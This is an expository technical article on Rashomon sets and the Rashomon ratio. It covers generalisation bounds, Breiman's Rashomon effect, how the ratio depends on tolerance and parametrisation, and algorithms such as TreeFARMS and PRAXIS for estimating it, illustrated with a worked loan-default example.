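# Rashomon sets and the Rashomon ratio as measures of generalisation in machine learning

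## Generalisation, and the fact that many models fit the same data

The Rashomon set of a prediction problem is the set of models that predict almost as well as the best model available, and the Rashomon ratio is the share of all candidate models that are in that set. The name comes from the film Rashomon, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers at Duke University proposed the ratio in 2019 as a measure of how simple a learning problem is. The ratio is appealing partly because a large value might go with good generalisation, meaning that models do about as well on new data as on their training data. Judging whether it does requires some statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples works.

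### Training data and new data

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. It has records of 10,000 past loans, each listing ten facts about the borrower, such as income and existing debt, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender considers only crude rules, each of which predicts default for everyone on the risky side of a cut-off for one fact. With 100 possible cut-offs for each fact, there are 1,000 rules. These rules form the hypothesis space, usually written F, which is the set of candidate models from which a learning algorithm selects one. Realistic hypothesis spaces are far larger, such as all decision trees of a certain depth or all possible weights of a neural network.

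A loss function scores each prediction, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A model's average loss on the training data is its empirical risk, so a rule that misjudges 2,700 of the 10,000 loans has an empirical risk of 0.27. Its true risk is its expected loss on a new loan from the same source. The lender wants to know the true risk but can only compute the empirical risk. The usual analysis links the two by assuming that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Sutherland (2025) concedes in the lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory* that this is "definitely not always true".

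If the lender picks the rule with the lowest empirical risk, 0.27, and its true risk is 0.28, the rule's generalisation gap is the difference, 0.01. If the best of the 1,000 rules has a true risk of 0.265, the chosen rule also has an excess risk of 0.015, which is how much worse it does on new loans than the best model in the hypothesis space. The gap, the excess risk and the true risk are easy to confuse. A rule that errs half the time on both old and new loans has a gap of zero but is useless, and a rule with no excess risk may still be poor if none of the lender's 1,000 rules is good.

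The gap between training and test error can be enormous when the hypothesis space is large, because a larger space offers many more ways to fit the noise as well as a better fit to the pattern. Sutherland fits polynomials of rising degree to noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. The cubic fit has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points. The polynomial of degree 14 has a training error of 0.00 and a test error of 778,473.

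### A bound that counts models

If the lender fixes a single rule before looking at the data, the gap is easy to bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, applies when each loss lies between 0 and some number b. With n training examples, the probability that the rule's empirical and true risks differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²/b²). For 10,000 loans and b = 1, the lender can be 95% confident that the two risks differ by less than 0.014.

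The rule that the lender actually uses is not of this kind, because the lender chose it for its score on those very loans. As Sutherland (2025) points out in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, the choice depends on the whole training set, so the chosen rule's losses on the training examples are no longer independent and the inequality does not apply. The lowest of 1,000 scores probably owes something to luck. The standard way out is to control all the rules at once, so that it no longer matters which one the lender picks or why. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the "union bound"), so the probability that any rule in F has a gap above ε is at most 2|F|·exp(−2nε²/b²), where |F| is the number of models. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound for a finite hypothesis space. With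 probability at least 1 − δ, every model's gap is at most

b · √( (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the proof in full for losses between 0 and 1.

For the lender, b = 1, |F| = 1,000 and n = 10,000, and we take δ = 0.05. Then ln 1,000 is about 6.91 and ln 40 is about 3.69. Their sum is 10.60, and the square root of 10.60/20,000 is about 0.023. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the chosen rule, with its empirical risk of 0.27, has a true risk between 0.247 and 0.293. With the same confidence, the chosen rule's empirical risk is at most 0.023 below its true risk and the best rule's is at most 0.023 above, so the excess risk from picking the rule with the lowest empirical risk is at most 0.046.

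The bound rises from 0.014 to 0.023 because the rule is chosen from a thousand candidates. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the logarithm of the number of models to having to learn which one is best. This term grows slowly, so a million rules instead of a thousand would raise the bound only to 0.030. For modern networks, though, the bound is still too loose to be useful. Sutherland considers a 100-megabyte network, which is small by current standards. A bound of this type needs about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of just one half, that training lands within 20 percentage points of the best such network. One reason is that the union bound counts the risk from every model separately, even when two networks differ by only 0.00001 in a single weight and make practically the same predictions.

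The bound also leaves out the distribution of the data. It contains only the number of models, the range of the loss, the number of examples and the failure probability. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, calls this a striking property. It is a strength because the guarantee holds for every distribution that the loans could come from. But it also means that the bound is no tighter when the distribution is easy to learn from, and this limitation motivates the rest of the subject.

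Suppose two lenders each have 1,000 rules and only fifty past loans. In the first lender's market, one rule has a true risk of 0.27 and the other 999 have a true risk of 0.45. In the second lender's market, 400 rules have true risks between 0.27 and 0.28, and the other 600 have a true risk of 0.45. The bound is 0.33 for both, which is almost useless, but the second lender is much better off. A few of the first lender's 999 poor rules may well score better than the good one by chance, and the lender then picks a bad rule. The second lender's top scorer is likely to be one of the 400 good rules, and it hardly matters which, because none of them is more than 0.01 worse than the best. The number of models in F is the same in both markets, so the difference comes from the number of good models.

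### Breiman and the Rashomon effect

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), four people give incompatible accounts of a violent death. The statistician Leo Breiman used the title to name something he kept finding in data, which was that many different models fit about equally well. His essay "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001) challenged his fellow statisticians. He estimated that 98% of them assumed a particular random process behind the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The other 2%, along with many people outside statistics, treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well.

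Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that a class of functions often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error. In linear regression, for example, an analyst looking for the best five-variable equation from 30 variables has about 140,000 to choose from, and Breiman observed that many of them generally come within 1% of the lowest error. He gave three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so which variables seem to matter depends on which equation the analyst picks.

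Breiman found the same thing in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman used this mainly as an argument against the first culture. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual checks of fit, and draw opposite conclusions about how nature works. He quoted a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder, which had already noted that data often support several models almost equally. As a remedy, he suggested averaging over many competing models, which in one study of toxic chemicals gave better predictions than a single four-variable model.

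Breiman also argued in his essay that there is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, a claim that has held up less well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that it conflicts with the Rashomon effect, because when a great many different models are good, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman missed this because "simple" then meant linear models and decision trees built by rules of thumb rather than by searching for the best tree. Rudin limits the argument to problems with noisy outcomes, such as predicting loan defaults, as opposed to recognising a chair in a photograph.

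The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on loan data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Average test accuracy ranged from 0.697 for a random forest to 0.738 for a small additive model, and most of the differences were no larger than the variation between test samples. But the models relied on different facts about the borrower. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left the additive model's loss unchanged. In the experiments of *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Those that did well on one held-out data set often did badly on another, so neither score could identify a best model.

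Breiman's concern in the essay was interpretation, and he did not measure the set of good models as a whole. He did not report how many of the 140,000 equations lie within 1% of the best, or what fraction that is, and he did not connect the number to performance on new data. For most kinds of model, nobody could have counted the good ones in 2001. Counting them has only recently become practical for small decision trees, where Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, now recover almost all of the near-optimal ones.

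### From an observation to a measured set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) took the first step in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, by treating the good models as a single set. They defined a Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose expected loss is no more than ε above that of a chosen reference model, and gave a matching version for loss measured on the sample. The paper had circulated as a preprint since 2018, and *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) used a similar definition. Both papers were about how much good models can differ in their reliance on a given variable. Fisher and colleagues computed the lowest and highest reliance in the set and applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in that score. They did not use the size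 of the set in their argument. Recidivism researchers were still using their definition in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

Semenova and Rudin (2019) introduced the Rashomon ratio, the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the whole hypothesis space, in *A study in Rashomon curves and volumes*, a preprint that set out to "quantify the Rashomon effect". They started from the common observation among practitioners that the standard algorithms all perform about equally well on a great many data sets. In those cases the resulting models tend to generalise, and there is often a simpler model that does just as well. Semenova and Rudin suspected that all of this happens because the set of good models is large, so different algorithms find different models in it, and at least one model in it is simple.

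The work appeared at a conference in 2022, with Ronald Parr as a third author and a different emphasis. The preprint's subtitle referred to a new perspective on generalisation and simplicity, whereas the published title is *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) compare the Rashomon ratio with the established complexity measures of learning theory, including the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a hypothesis space can label in every possible way. None of the established measures they consider takes the set of good models into account. However, they add that those measures are meant to explain generalisation, whereas the ratio, given some further assumptions, helps to tell whether a simpler model of equal accuracy exists.

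The ratio also doesn't measure much of what troubled Breiman. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (a 2026 paper) distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from how much their predictions differ and how much they rely on different inputs. The Rashomon ratio measures the number of such models, as a fraction of the hypothesis space.

The two lenders with fifty loans suggest that the share of good models may help predict performance on new data, but a high share doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. A third lender works in a market where defaults are coin flips. All 1,000 of its rules have a true risk of 0.5, so every rule is as good as the best and the share of good models is 100%. The excess risk is zero whichever rule the lender picks, but none of the rules predicts defaults better than chance.

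## How the Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio are defined

The two lenders' shares of good rules were easy to calculate because each lender had a finite list of rules. In real problems, the hypothesis space is often infinite, so a phrase like "40% of the models" has no clear meaning until we choose how to measure the size of a set of models.

### The empirical, true and anchored sets

Semenova and colleagues begin with what a practitioner can compute. Given a data set, a hypothesis space F and a loss function, the empirical Rashomon set contains every model f with

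L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ.

Here L̂ is the empirical risk, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest empirical risk, and θ ≥ 0 is the tolerance. If the loss counts mistakes and θ is 0.01, the set contains the models that make at most one more mistake per hundred training examples than the best model. The analyst chooses θ, and no theory determines the right value. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes the choice as dependent on the application. Semenova and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments.

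The true Rashomon set is defined in the same way, but it uses the true risk L instead of the empirical risk, and its benchmark is f*, the model with the lowest true risk. It is the more interesting set because it contains the models that do nearly as well as possible on new data, but in practice it is unknown, like the true risk.

We can compute it in an invented example. Suppose that a lender has one risk score for each applicant and that half of all applicants default. Among those who repay, the score follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Among those who default, the mean is +1 and the standard deviation is again 1. Each model is a threshold t and predicts default for every score above t. It misjudges the repayers above t and the defaulters below t, so its true risk is

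L(t) = ½[1 − Φ(t + 1)] + ½Φ(t − 1),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. By symmetry the best threshold is 0, which misjudges 15.9% of applicants. A threshold of 0.67 misses 37% of the defaulters and wrongly flags 5% of the repayers, for an overall error rate of 20.9%. That is 0.05 worse than the best, so at a tolerance of 0.05 the true Rashomon set is the interval from about −0.67 to 0.67.

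Now suppose the lender does not know these distributions and has only four past loans. Two borrowers with scores of −2 and −1 repaid, and two with scores of 1 and 2 defaulted. Every threshold between −1 and 1 classifies all four correctly, and every other threshold misclassifies at least one. The empirical Rashomon set at the same tolerance is therefore the interval from −1 to 1. It includes a threshold of 0.9, which is not in the true set.

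The empirical and true Rashomon sets become more alike with more data. Semenova and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that if a single model fixed in advance has true risk at most η, its empirical risk is unlikely to exceed η + ε. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability of this is below 1%. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a guarantee for the whole set. If the analyst widens the empirical tolerance by a suitable margin, the empirical set contains the entire true set with high probability, and the extra models drop out as the sample grows.

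The anchored Rashomon set contains all models whose risk is at most a fixed number η, whatever the best model achieves. It also has a true and an empirical form. With an anchor of 0.20, the lender's true anchored set contains the thresholds from about −0.60 to 0.60. With an anchor of 0.15 it is empty, because even the best threshold has an error rate above 0.15. The coin-flip lender's rules are all in the true Rashomon set, but none is in the true anchored set with η = 0.3. Anchored sets are convenient in proofs because their cut-off does not depend on the data.

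Some authors, like Fisher and colleagues, compare models with a reference model instead of the best one. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, the reference is any model with satisfactory performance, and the risk is the error on test data. A mediocre reference model enlarges the set, which then also contains every model that performs better than the reference. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) also uses a reference model, but builds the set from several kinds of model at once. Earlier work generally kept to one kind to make the estimation feasible. The 2022 definitions remain the usual starting point, and *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) restates them almost unchanged before defining a similar set for explanations.

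### From a set to a ratio

The Rashomon ratio requires one more ingredient, the reference distribution ρ, which is a probability distribution over the hypothesis space. The ratio is the total probability that ρ assigns to the Rashomon set:

R(F, θ) = ∫ 1[f is in the Rashomon set] dρ(f).

The bracketed term equals 1 for models in the set and 0 for all others, so the ratio is the probability that a model drawn at random from ρ is nearly as good as the best. The ratio can be true, empirical or anchored, depending on which set the formula uses. Drawing many models from ρ and taking the fraction that fall in the set gives an estimate.

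When F is finite and ρ weights all models equally, the integral reduces to the number of models in the set divided by the number in F. For the two lenders with fifty loans, this gives true ratios of 1/1,000 and 400/1,000 at a tolerance of 0.01.

When the models form a continuous range and ρ is uniform over it, the ratio is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of F. For thresholds, volume means length. If the lender draws a threshold uniformly from −3 to 3, the thresholds with error rates within 0.05 of the best take up 1.33 of the 6 units. The true ratio is therefore about 0.22, which is the chance that the lender draws one of them. In the sample of four loans, the empirical ratio is 2/6, or 0.33.

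Suppose the lender now allows thresholds from −10 to 10. The good thresholds are the same, but the wider range adds many bad ones. The true ratio falls to 1.33/20, or about 0.07, only because the denominator is larger. The borrowers have not changed, the best threshold is still 0, and any sensible learning algorithm would find the same rule as before.

Allowing every threshold on the line does not avoid the problem. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, point out that a uniform distribution cannot cover an unbounded set of parameters. An analyst who wants uniform weights has to limit the range or describe the models in another way.

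### Counting predictions instead of models

Many of the models that enter the ratio are practically the same. In the four-loan sample, for example, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 give identical predictions for every borrower. Semenova and Rudin therefore introduced a second measure, the pattern Rashomon ratio, which Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) define in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. A model's pattern is the list of its predictions on the training examples. The pattern Rashomon ratio is the number of distinct patterns produced by models in the Rashomon set, divided by the number produced by models in F.

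The four loans allow only five patterns, because a threshold affects the predictions only through the number of scores above it.

| Threshold | Loans predicted to default | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | all four | 2 |
| −2 to −1 | the top three | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | the top two | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | the top one | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | none | 2 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, only the middle pattern is good enough, so the pattern ratio is 1/5, or 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary empirical ratio. At a tolerance of 0.25, which permits one mistake, the pattern ratio is 3/5 and the ordinary ratio is 4/6. If the range widens to run from −10 to 10, the ordinary ratio at a tolerance of 0.05 falls from 0.33 to 0.10. The pattern ratio stays at 0.20 because every new threshold produces either the first pattern or the last, which were already counted.

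Semenova and Rudin wanted this kind of stability. Their example is a linear model that includes a person's age in both years and days. Infinitely many pairs of coefficients then give the same predictions, and the pattern ratio counts them as one.

The price is that the pattern ratio ignores how common each pattern is: one that a tiny sliver of models produces counts as much as one that half of them produce. In very rich hypothesis spaces it also loses touch with the problem. Semenova and Rudin show that, as the space grows without limit, the pattern ratio approaches the share of all possible labellings of the n training examples that contain at most θn mistakes:

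(number of ways to choose at most θn of the n examples) / 2ⁿ.

This expression depends only on the tolerance and the number of examples. For 100 examples and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻²³, whether the task is predicting defaults or recognising tumours.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) covers a similar case, in which any set of changes to the predictions counts as a model if the loss of accuracy stays within the tolerance θ. The size of the Rashomon set then grows as Bᴺ, where N is the number of people in the data and B rises from 1 to 2 as θ grows. If the losses from changing individual predictions are spread evenly, B is at most exp(π√(θ/3)), which is close to the exact values on three real data sets when θ is small. At θ = 0.01, this formula gives a B of about 1.2. Each additional person then multiplies the number of good labellings by about 1.2 and the number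 of all labellings by 2, so the share of good ones shrinks by about 40% per person.

### An exact formula for ridge regression

For most kinds of model the ratio has no closed form. Ridge regression is an exception. It predicts a number from p features by giving each feature a weight, and it chooses the list of weights ω that minimises

L̂(ω) = (Xω − Y)ᵀ(Xω − Y) + C ωᵀω.

X is the table of features with one row per example, Y is the list of outcomes, and C sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The risk here is the sum of squared errors plus the penalty, whereas earlier examples used an average. Setting the risk's derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + CI)ω̂ = XᵀY, where ω̂ is the vector of best weights and I is the identity matrix.

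Now move away from the best weights by some amount δ. Expanding the squares gives

L̂(ω̂ + δ) − L̂(ω̂) = δᵀ(XᵀX + CI)δ + 2δᵀ[(XᵀX + CI)ω̂ − XᵀY].

The square bracket is zero because of the equation for ω̂, so only the first term remains. The Rashomon set therefore consists of all weights ω̂ + δ for which δᵀ(XᵀX + CI)δ ≤ θ. This is an ellipsoid centred on ω̂ with half-axes of length √(θ/(σᵢ² + C)), where σ₁ to σₚ are the singular values of X, which measure how strongly the features vary in each of p perpendicular directions. The more the data vary in a direction, the less the weights can change in that direction without leaving the set.

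The volume of an ellipsoid is the volume of the unit ball times the product of the half-axes. Dividing by V(F), the volume of the hypothesis space, gives the formula that Semenova and colleagues derived in 2022:

R̂(F, θ) = π^(p/2) θ^(p/2) / (Γ(p/2 + 1) · V(F)) × ∏ᵢ 1/√(σᵢ² + C),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Take two features for which σᵢ² + C equals 100 and 4, and a tolerance of 1. The half-axes are 0.1 and 0.5, and the ellipse has an area of 0.157. If each weight can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the hypothesis space has an area of 100 and the ratio is 0.0016.

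The ratio grows as the tolerance to the power p/2, where p is the number of features. Doubling the tolerance multiplies the ratio by 2 with two features, by 32 with ten, and by about 10¹⁵ with a hundred. With many features, a small change in the tolerance, which the analyst picks by judgement, can affect the ratio more than any difference between data sets.

The formula does not include the outcomes Y, so it gives the same ratio at the same tolerance for two data sets with the same features, even if the outcomes follow a perfect straight line in one and are pure noise in the other. The ratio here therefore does not measure how well the models fit. Semenova and colleagues call ridge regression unusual in this respect and note that for other methods the ratio generally depends on the outcomes. The outcomes do determine the centre of the ellipsoid in ridge regression, and the formula no longer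 holds if that centre is so close to the edge of F that part of the ellipsoid falls outside.

Duplicate features are also a problem, because an exact copy of a feature produces a singular value of zero. Without a penalty (C = 0), the corresponding axis is infinitely long, since raising the weight on one copy and lowering it on the other by the same amount changes no prediction. Semenova and Rudin removed the redundancy by replacing the features with their principal components, the main directions of variation in the data.

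### What the value depends on

For the lender's thresholds between −3 and 3, the true Rashomon ratio rises from 0.10 at a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.22 at 0.05 and 0.33 at 0.10. It is 1 at tolerances of 0.33 and above, because even the worst threshold in the range then counts as near-optimal.

The loss function matters for the same reason. In their analysis of two normal classes, Semenova and colleagues add the error rates of the two classes, whereas the lender's risk averages them. Their loss is twice as large, so a tolerance of 0.05 on it equals a tolerance of 0.025 on the lender's risk. The good thresholds then run only from −0.46 to 0.46, and the ratio is 0.15.

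Coupkova and Boutin write that the choice of reference distribution is "to a large extent, arbitrary", and that an analyst can adapt it to the problem to raise the ratio. In their own calculation, they describe a threshold rule as the sign of px + c. Scaling p and c by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, so each rule corresponds to a point on a circle, and a uniform distribution over the circle covers all thresholds on the line without limiting their range. For two classes like the lender's and a tolerance of 0.05, they estimated a ratio of about 0.36 from 1,000 random rules. The exact value is 0.37. This is higher than the 0.22 for thresholds drawn uniformly from −3 to 3, because half of their thresholds fall between −1 and 1, compared with a third of those drawn from −3 to 3.

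But the circle is no more neutral than the interval, because it gives more weight to thresholds near zero. If the lender added 100 to every score, the classes would sit at 99 and 101, and the ratio would drop to about 0.00004.

Parametrisation, or how numbers are used to describe the models, has the same effect. In the lender's market, an applicant with score x defaults with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), so the lender could state each rule as a cut-off on the probability of default instead of the score. The rules would be the same, but a uniform distribution over cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives a ratio of 0.58, since every cut-off between 0.21 and 0.79 is good enough.

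| How the lender draws a threshold | True ratio at tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from −1 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Uniformly over probabilities of default | 0.58 |
| Uniformly over the circle | 0.37 |
| Uniformly from −3 to 3 | 0.22 |
| Uniformly from −10 to 10 | 0.07 |

None of these is the correct value. Drawing models from the same distribution as the training procedure is at least a principled choice, and Coupkova and Boutin do this for neural networks with random starting weights. The ratio then depends on the details of training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, networks that differed in their starting weights often varied more in accuracy than networks that differed in the order of the training data or in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so fewer of them came within a fixed tolerance of the best. On easier image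 data sets, such as handwritten digits, every network in the pool was in the Rashomon set even at a small tolerance.

For neural networks, the Rashomon ratio also depends on whether one counts functions or parameters. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer of ten changes the weights but not the predictions, so the same function can have more than 3.6 million settings of the weights. Counting weight settings uniformly therefore gives some functions far more influence than others. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that the architecture over-represents simple functions that generalise well. If that is right, the ratio over weights could be much larger than the ratio over functions for the same network and data.

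### Comparing ratios across hypothesis spaces

Semenova and Rudin divided the volume of the Rashomon set by the volume of the hypothesis space because the raw sizes of Rashomon sets from very different spaces are not comparable. This only partly solves the problem, because the denominator also counts models that nobody would consider. Suppose the lender adds the reverse of every threshold rule, predicting default for scores below t. All the new rules are worse than chance, but they double the denominator, so the ratio falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

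In a breast cancer data set with about six important features, Semenova and colleagues found that adding columns of random noise lowered the ratio for decision trees and adding copies of the useful features raised it. Neither change adds any information about the disease. Regularisation, which is any penalty or limit that favours simpler models, tends to raise the ratio because it removes models from the hypothesis space. It usually also raises the lowest achievable empirical risk, so more of the remaining models are within the tolerance.

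Model size can affect the Rashomon ratio more than anything else does. For decision trees of depth seven, Semenova and colleagues treat ratios of around 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰ as large. Such a tree has 128 leaves, each with one of two possible labels, so any one labelling has a probability of (½)¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Their sampling method weights every tree by this probability, and they acknowledge that it determines the order of magnitude of their results. For a tree of depth six, which has 64 leaves, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

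Coupkova and Boutin derived a lower bound of the order of 10⁻¹⁰ on the Rashomon ratio for a two-layer neural network and a data set of iris flowers, and they found it encouraging next to the 10⁻³⁹ for trees. But the network figure is calculated over random starting weights and the tree figure over random leaf labels, so the gap of 29 orders of magnitude is not evidence that networks make the problem easier.

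Rashomon ratios are safer to compare across data sets when the hypothesis space, loss, tolerance and reference distribution stay fixed. Semenova and colleagues aimed for this by using trees of depth seven for all 38 data sets they compared. They also converted data sets with more than two classes to two, because an extra class would have lowered the ratio by itself. But the data sets had between 3 and 784 features, so trees of the same depth still formed a different hypothesis space for each one.

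## How the ratio is estimated

A formula gives the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression and for the lender's thresholds. For most other hypothesis spaces an analyst has to estimate it, which is hard because good models are often extremely rare. Researchers have listed the good models one by one, drawn models at random, drawn them from a distribution that favours good ones, and measured the region of similar networks around a single trained network. Several of these methods measure something other than the ratio, so their results are not interchangeable.

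### Listing the good decision trees

TreeFARMS, an exact algorithm that Xin and colleagues published in 2022, lists the whole Rashomon set for small decision trees. A tree's score is the number of training examples it misclassifies plus a penalty for every leaf. The algorithm returns all trees whose score is within a set limit, usually a few per cent above the lowest score.

Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans and sets a penalty of 200 per leaf. If the best tree has four leaves and makes 2,500 mistakes, its mistakes and leaf penalties total 3,300, and a tolerance of 3% sets the limit at 3,399. A tree with three leaves can then make up to 2,799 mistakes, and a tree with five leaves up to 2,399.

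Checking every tree is infeasible because, by a count that Heile and colleagues cite, there are 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees for a depth of four and only 20 yes-or-no features. Exact algorithms avoid most of this work by treating each group of examples that can reach a node as a separate problem, storing its solution for reuse, and abandoning branches that cannot stay within the budget. TreeFARMS identifies each group by a string of bits, one per training example. With 11 million examples, each string takes up 1.4 megabytes, and a search can produce very many of them. SORTeD, a newer exact algorithm, identifies each group by the splits that lead to it. This saves memory but repeats work whenever different splits lead to the same group.

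PRAXIS, the 2026 algorithm of Heile and colleagues, gives up the guarantee of finding every tree in exchange for speed. It starts with all the training examples and the full budget. For each feature, it splits the examples in two and runs a fast, approximate tree-builder on each half. If the combined objective value of the two trees exceeds the budget, PRAXIS drops the split. Otherwise it searches both halves in the same way, each with its own budget, until it reaches the depth limit or the budget is too small for another split.

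Suppose the lender splits the loans by income, and the quick trees have objective values of 1,500 for the low-income half and 1,880 for the high-income half. The total of 3,380 is within the budget of 3,399, so PRAXIS keeps the split and searches the low-income half with a budget of 3,399 − 1,880 = 1,519. If it finds a tree there with an objective value of 1,480, the high-income half gets a budget of 1,919. If it then finds a tree for that half with a value of 1,850, the budget for the low-income half rises to 1,549 and PRAXIS searches it again. This continues until neither half improves. The output is a compact graph from which the analyst can read off the trees in order of objective value.

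Every tree in the final list is within the budget, but PRAXIS can miss others that are too. If the quick trees for another split cost 3,410 when the best possible ones cost 3,390, PRAXIS drops the split and loses every tree that starts with it. Heile and colleagues prove that PRAXIS finds a given tree if a certain sum is within the budget at every internal node. The sum is the total cost of the quick trees for the node's two children and for all the branches that split off on the way down to it. A larger starting budget or a better tree-builder recovers more trees but takes longer.

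Heile and colleagues timed the algorithms on trees of depth five, with a penalty of 2% of the examples per leaf and a tolerance of 3%. They stopped any run that exceeded 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Examples | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
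| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | not finished | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | not finished | not finished | 40 minutes |

TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 data sets in the main comparison. On the Churn data, PRAXIS used 279 megabytes of memory and SORTeD used 22 gigabytes. On 22 data sets with an exact list of the trees, PRAXIS found on average at least 98.4% of them, and on most of these data sets it found them all. This check leaves out the hardest data sets because no exact list exists for them.

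A list of good trees gives only the numerator of the ratio. The denominator is easier to calculate, though easy to get wrong. Let T(d, k) be the number of trees of depth at most d with k yes-or-no features, where no path uses a feature twice and each leaf can have either label. A tree is either a single leaf or a split on one of the k features with a subtree on each side, so T(0, k) = 2 and

T(d, k) = 2 + k · T(d − 1, k − 1)².

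For 20 features and a depth of four, this gives 4.4 × 10²³ trees. The figure of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ comes from the same recursion with 1 in place of 2, which assumes that the data determine the label of every leaf. PRAXIS counts two trees that differ only in a label separately if both are within the budget, so the larger number is the correct denominator. Dividing by the smaller one would make the ratio about 50,000 times too large. Even with the correct denominator, the penalty on leaves makes the ratio hard to interpret. About four in five of the 4.4 × 10²³ trees have all 16 leaves and so incur a penalty equivalent to misclassifying 32% of the examples, which leaves them little chance of being near-optimal.

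Listing the trees also becomes impossible when the set is large, because the running time of PRAXIS grows in proportion to the number of trees it finds. A set can be large even when its ratio is tiny. There are more than 10¹⁸⁷ full trees of depth seven with 20 yes-or-no features, so a ratio of 10⁻³⁹ would still mean about 10¹⁴⁸ trees.

### Drawing models at random

The simplest alternative to a list is to draw N models from the reference distribution, compute each one's risk, and take the fraction that falls within the tolerance. Since each draw is either in the set or not, Hoeffding's inequality applies. Coupkova and Boutin use it to show that the fraction differs from the ratio by ε or more with a probability of at most

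2·exp(−2Nε²).

With 1,000 models and ε = 0.05, this is 0.013, so the estimate is within 0.05 of the ratio with a probability of about 98%.

An error of 0.05 is acceptable if the ratio is 0.36, as in Coupkova and Boutin's example of thresholds on a circle, but far too large if the ratio is 10⁻⁶. In that case, 1,000 draws almost certainly include no good model, and the resulting estimate of zero is within the allowed error but does not distinguish a ratio of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻³⁰. Zero hits in 1,000 draws show only that the ratio is probably below 0.003. When Coupkova and Boutin separated two normal classes in ten dimensions with linear classifiers, some of their estimates were 0.001 and some were 0, although they prove that the true ratio is always positive.

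When the ratio R is small, the relative error matters, which is the standard error of the estimate divided by R. With N draws, it is about 1/√(NR), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/R draws. That is 10⁸ draws for a ratio of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴¹ for a ratio of 10⁻³⁹.

The guarantee also assumes that the analyst can tell which models are in the set, but with real loans the models' true risk is unknown. The analyst must also know the risk of the best model in the whole space. The best sampled model is usually worse than the best overall, so using its risk instead makes the cut-off too lenient and the estimated ratio too high.

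Coupkova and Boutin's first theorem deals with these problems by switching to the anchored set, which needs no best model, and by allowing for errors in the estimated risks. Write R(η) for the true anchored ratio with anchor η. The estimate from N models and n examples lies between R(η − ε) − s and R(η + ε) + s with a probability of at least

[1 − 2·exp(−2nε²/(Nb²))]ᴺ · [1 − exp(−Ns²)]²,

where b is the largest possible loss, ε allows for the limited data, and s allows for the limited number of models. The printed theorem omits the 2 in the first bracket, but the proof includes it.

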